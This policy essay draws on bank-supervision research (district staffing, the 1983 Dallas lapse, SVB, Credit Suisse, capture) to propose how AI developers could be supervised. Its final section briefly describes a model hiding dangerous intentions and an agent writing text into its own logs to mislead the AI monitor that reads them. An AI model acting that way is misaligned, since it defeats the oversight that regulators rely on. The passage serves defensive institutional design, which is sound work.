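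Supervisors spend more time on the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison would make heavily supervised banks look riskier than others even if supervision worked. Three studies avoid this problem by examining banks that received more, less or stricter supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

### More attention under the same rules

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses differences between the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose borders date from 1913. Each district's staff concentrate on its largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $20 billion bank therefore matters much more to supervisors in St Louis than it would in New York.

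In a 2019 version of the paper, Hirtle and colleagues estimate that roughly the top five banks in each district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. They compared these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. Bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of the top-ranked banks' lending, and the difference in risk was greater in downturns. A 20% increase in hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and didn't grow noticeably more slowly.

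The study leaves out the very largest banks because there are no comparable banks to match them with. It measures how long supervisors worked but not how well, and it can't show whether meetings, data requests or ratings produced the effect. A leading local bank may also be cautious regardless of supervision because it has a more valuable business to protect. Hirtle and colleagues tried to account for this but couldn't rule it out.

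### Two supervisors for almost 500 companies

In September 1983 a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned. The only two remaining field supervisors divided the five-state district and tried to cover almost 500 associations.

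Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered associations in this district with those elsewhere, which followed the same federal rules. In a 2018 draft, they report that by the end of 1985 the lack of supervision had raised the share of assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. The associations in the district also grew 15% to 21% faster.

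The associations' reported capital rose slightly relative to assets, but only because they made more use of accounting devices such as deferred losses. Without these devices, their capital fell by about 1% of assets. A supervisor who relied on the reported ratio would have thought the associations were becoming safer.

Early in 1986, other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. They sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, and the growth in extra risk stopped.

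Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the additional risk raised the odds of failure by 30%. About 26% of associations outside the district failed, which is odds of 0.26 ÷ 0.74, or 0.35. Raising those odds by 30% gives 0.46, and the probability becomes

0.46 ÷ (1 + 0.46) ≈ 0.31

or about 5 percentage points more. They attribute 24 extra failures to the lapse, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Even at a generous $100,000 each, the 37 people who left would have cost only $7.4 million over two years.

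Kandrac and Schlusche call their own failure estimate naive, and it depends on a single event in a single region. But they checked the most obvious alternative explanations. The pattern held in Arkansas, which produced little oil, so the collapse in oil prices doesn't explain it. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. The weakest part of the comparison with AI is that supervision almost disappeared, so the study shows the danger of having hardly any supervisors but provides much less evidence about the value of increasing a team from 12 to 20.

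### The same bank under two supervisors

State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, usually at intervals of 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same bank under the same rules. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, their sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010.

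In a 2013 draft, Agarwal and colleagues found that federal officials made 62% of downgrades but only 45% of upgrades. Ratings therefore tended to worsen after a federal examination and recover after a state one. Banks also held more capital and admitted to more bad loans after federal examinations. Some began to adjust their figures in the six months before the federal examiners arrived.

The gap matters because leniency seems to let banks put off fixing their problems. Banks that state officials had rated much more generously than federal officials did were more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove leniency caused the trouble.

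State officials were most lenient when local unemployment was high. They may have been trying to protect jobs and lending, although banks most need attention when the economy is weak. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

Federal Reserve economists wrote or co-wrote all three studies. They had access to confidential records that few outsiders can check, and their employer has an interest in the answer. This warrants some caution, but the third study is hardly flattering to supervisors in general.

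Stricter supervision could make banks too timid, but it does not always reduce lending. Some earlier research found that tougher standards slowed lending. *The Death of a Regulator*, by Granja and Leuz, however, reports that savings associations increased their lending to small businesses by about 10% after the United States abolished their specialist supervisor and stricter agencies took over. The increase was mostly among well-capitalised institutions and those that changed how they were managed.

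### How much of this applies to AI?

The result that applies most readily to AI is that companies respond to whether anyone is supervising them, even when the written rules stay the same. The savings associations took more risk within months, and an AI developer can change its practices faster than a lender can build a property portfolio. A government that sets up a supervisor and then lets most of its staff leave could therefore quickly lose much of the benefit.

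The rotation study suggests that if governments share responsibility for AI, officials in California, New York and Brussels could read the same safety report and reach different conclusions. Like state bank examiners, they may be more lenient with a developer that provides many local jobs or that the government considers vital to competition with China.

It is much harder to transfer the estimates of how far supervision reduces risk. Suppose that a supervised developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and an unsupervised one has a 2% chance. To have about an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a common rule of thumb says that each group needs

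16 × 0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,400

years of operation, where 0.015 is the average of the two rates. With five developers in each group, that would take more than 470 years.

Bank researchers avoid this problem by studying bad loans and unstable earnings, which often come before a failure. Nobody has shown that any measure of an AI company's behaviour predicts catastrophe in the same way. There is also no good comparison group, because a law would probably cover all the leading developers at once.

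Supervisors could still run small experiments. Each quarter, they could randomly choose some of a company's research groups for close examination, then compare how quickly the examined and unexamined groups repair failed safeguards. This would show whether examinations change what engineers do, though not whether they prevent catastrophes.

### Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve published the number that April in its own review.

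The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. As interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Most of the deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully, so customers had good reason to move their money quickly if they became worried. On 9 March 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion.

The bank had a record of the problem, which is the first step of the five-step test. Its own tests had shown since 2017 that it sometimes exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk. Managers noticed, but in April 2022 they changed their model's assumptions, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the real risk. Before the London Whale losses, JPMorgan's traders had also benefited from a new model that lowered the measured risk.

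Supervisors received much of this information but were slow to understand it. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and a team that handled larger firms took over its supervision. That team issued six findings about the bank's liquidity in November 2021, but supervisors kept rating its management as satisfactory until the summer of 2022.

The clearest failure was at the final step. After lowering the rating, supervisors began to prepare a confidential agreement to fix the problems, but they hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed about seven months later. Supervisors told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

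Nobody needed to be dishonest or lazy for this to happen. Waiting another month for better evidence often seems reasonable, and an official who restricts a bank that then survives may never be able to show that the restriction was necessary. Public orders seem to help, since banks tend to reduce risk after receiving one, according to research summarised by Liberty Street Economics, a blog by New York Fed economists.

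Michael Barr, who wrote the review while he was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded that supervisors should act faster and more forcefully. His successor, Michelle Bowman, instead blames too much attention to procedures, the view behind the reforms of 2025 and 2026. Both have a point. Supervisors can overlook the two findings that could destroy the bank when they are in a list of 31, but a higher standard of proof would probably not have made anyone act sooner on those two.

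An AI supervisor should therefore set a deadline for each serious finding to lead to a repair, a restriction or a written decision to wait. Seven months would be far too long to draft an agreement with a developer that releases a new model every few months.

### Credit Suisse

Nine days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Swiss government announced that UBS would take over its rival Credit Suisse, which had been through years of scandals and losses. Credit Suisse's customers had been withdrawing their money since the previous autumn.

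FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, published its own account that December. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 inspections at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. Since 2012 it had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank. The problems left records, and FINMA found many of them. It also acted more often than the American supervisors had at Silicon Valley Bank, but the Swiss bank still didn't change enough.

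FINMA said its legal powers were too weak. It couldn't fine a bank, and Switzerland had no system that made named senior managers answerable for particular duties. FINMA asked for the power to fine and for such a system. An AI regulator such as California's emergency office, which can't order a repair, would reach the limits of its powers much sooner.

The supervisory failure belongs at the fifth step, but FINMA's limited powers explain only part of it. Regulators have an interest in blaming the law, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later criticised FINMA for using its existing powers to ease Credit Suisse's capital requirements in 2017. Tougher action may also have been harder to justify because the bank officially met its requirements until its final days.

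### Material and cultural capture

Some people suspect that supervisors hesitate because of regulatory capture, meaning that they have come to serve the industry. In material capture, an official benefits from being lenient, such as by getting a well-paid job at the company. In cultural capture, an official sincerely comes to see the world as the company does. James Kwak, a legal scholar, has suggested that regulators are more easily persuaded by people who belong to the same social group, have higher status or know them personally.

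Cultural capture is harder to detect because no one has to break a rule. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. He described a culture in which supervisors deferred to banks, staff were afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus could weaken a criticism until it meant very little.

AI supervisors may be especially vulnerable to influence from the companies they supervise. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them have worked together or hope to. A supervisor may also sympathise with a company that talks sincerely about safety and become less willing to check what it does.

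The Government Accountability Office's 2019 report examined the OCC's safeguards against capture, but did not try to prove that examiners had become too lenient. Examiners didn't have to record important conversations with bankers, so if an examiner later dropped a criticism, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the bank had produced good evidence or simply talked the examiner out of it.

The evidence on the "revolving door" between regulators and industry is less damning than its reputation suggests. Agarwal and colleagues used online CVs to estimate how many state examiners later found jobs in finance. States where more examiners did so were stricter with banks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were lenient to win future jobs. One possible explanation is that banks want to hire capable examiners, who find more problems.

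*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people left regulators for private jobs when enforcement was intense. That fits the idea that banks pay for knowledge of the rules, but if they do, officials have a different bad incentive, which is to make the rules complicated.

Neither result rules out that some individuals did favours for future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found evidence of such favours among American patent examiners, who approved more applications from firms that later hired them. Patent examiners make many separate decisions about identifiable firms, so favouritism is easier to measure in their work than in a bank supervisor's conversations. A supervisor who works with one AI developer for years would face a similar temptation, but any favours would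 be much harder to detect in data.

### The price of staying independent

Rotation is the most common remedy. A new official may question things that the last one had stopped noticing, but knowledge of the company leaves with the old one. If it takes a year to learn how a company works, a senior officer who stays for the New York average of 2.3 years spends only

(2.3 − 1) ÷ 2.3 ≈ 0.57

or 57% of the posting fully informed. With a five-year posting, the share is 80%.

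Evidence on the value of this knowledge is mixed. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes research finding that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after supervisors closed local offices, especially where the closure meant a longer drive for the supervisor. Nearby officials seem to pick up information that doesn't appear in accounts. But the visiting staff who arrived in Dallas in 1986 knew nothing about the local associations and still stopped the growth in risk. The abuses there were flagrant enough for a competent stranger to recognise. Recognising subtle problems at an AI company probably requires more familiarity with the company.

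A sensible arrangement would move each official after four or five years and never replace the lead supervisor and deputy in the same year. Each outgoing official should also leave a written list of unresolved doubts, including those too weak to count as findings.

Cooling-off periods, which delay an official's move to the company, deal only with material capture. A long ban could also put off the best applicants, because few researchers in their thirties want to give up most of their possible employers for three years. The government could pay departing officials part of their salary during a one-year ban, which would cost far less than leaving posts empty.

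Horizontal reviews help against both kinds of capture. If four teams criticise an untested shutdown procedure and the fifth accepts one, the fifth team's lead supervisor has to explain why. The reviews won't help if all five teams share the industry's assumptions.

A second agency can bring a different perspective, but its effect depends on how the agencies share the work. Before 1994, state and federal agencies each examined many state banks every year. When the agencies began taking turns, examiners gave milder ratings and banks held slightly less capital, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The change reduced banks' paperwork somewhat but weakened the stricter supervisor.

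Two agencies can also hinder each other. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed the 2008 failure of Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank, largely on delays caused by inconsistent oversight from two federal agencies. For AI, the second agency should be able to start its own examination and publish a disagreement, but not to veto the first agency's orders.

Outside reviewers could check a sample of the supervisor's files every year, including findings that officials closed without action. Reviews usually come after a disaster, when everyone knows which warning mattered. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers of AI companies judge a decision by whether the people who made it disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, rather than by its outcome. The same test would suit supervisors. Officials judged by outcomes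 might order a delay whenever there was any doubt, because nobody would blame them for a disaster that might have happened anyway.

### Pay, skill and numbers

From 2016 to 2022 the assets of American banks grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%, according to its review of Silicon Valley Bank. The number of supervisors per dollar of assets therefore fell by

1 − 0.97 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.29

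or 29%. This doesn't prove that more staff would have saved the bank. Officials already had the main facts, and Agarwal and colleagues found that training and experience mattered more than the number of examiners per bank. Numbers probably matter most when they are very low, as in Dallas. The roughly 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit may be closer to that situation than to a well-staffed bank regulator.

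The ratio of supervisors to company staff is by itself a poor measure of whether a supervisory team is large enough. Twelve officials might keep up with a developer of 3,000 people if the company keeps good records, but not if they have to reconstruct every decision from chat messages. Better measures are how much of its planned work the supervisory team finishes and how long serious findings go unanswered. If the backlog grows for two quarters in a row, the team needs more people or fewer tasks.

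Pay is a harder problem. The ordinary American civil service scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, and leading AI developers often offer experienced researchers several times as much. In 1989 Congress gave federal bank regulators more freedom to set pay, largely because the regulators were losing examiners to the industry. An AI supervisor would need at least the same freedom. Company fees would fund the supervisor, so higher salaries needn't cost taxpayers anything.

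A team needs a few people who could have designed the company's tests, but not every official has to be a top researcher. An accountant or a former safety inspector may be better at noticing that a manager has signed the same exemption every month. The government could keep the rarest specialists in a central group that helps all the teams. It could also arrange in advance to borrow staff from other agencies, as the savings supervisors eventually did.

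### Can supervisors use AI themselves?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, announced in 2026 that it intends to become an "agentic regulator". National Law Review (2026) reports that one AI agent will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day, more than its staff could read. It is also building tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its money-laundering supervision in 2028. It plans to use generative AI to review documents that firms send.

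The FCA wants these tools to find early warning signs and leave staff more time for complicated work. That is reasonable for a regulator with tens of thousands of small firms, most of which would otherwise get almost no attention. But even a fairly accurate tool produces many false alarms. Suppose that 90 of the 9,000 firms are breaking the rules, and the agent flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It flags

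0.9 × 90 + 0.05 × 8,910 ≈ 527

firms, of which only 81, or about 15%, have done anything wrong. Staff must still investigate the rest, and some innocent firms may become too cautious. The Mills Review, which recommended that the FCA adopt AI agents, warned that closer monitoring could discourage innovation and reasonable risk-taking unless the regulator set its thresholds carefully.

An AI supervisor has the opposite problem, because it oversees only a few companies but has an enormous amount of material about each. Its agents could compare this month's safety report with the last one, list every promise a developer has not kept, or search logs for a known type of misbehaviour. These jobs are tedious, but a human can check the results quickly.

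Judging whether a model is deceiving people is less suited to automation. Market regulators can test their tools on many past cases of abuse, but there are few confirmed cases of a dangerous model hiding its intentions. The supervisor might also have to rent its AI from a company it supervises, and that company's model could overlook the same faults in a transcript that the company's own monitors missed. An agent under investigation might also write text to mislead the model that reads its logs.

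The supervisor should therefore use models from at least two developers, run them on its own computers where possible and regularly test them with planted cases. A named official should make every decision to restrict a company and be able to explain it without citing the tool's score. Better software would have done little for Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had already found the problems but still needed to decide what to do about them.
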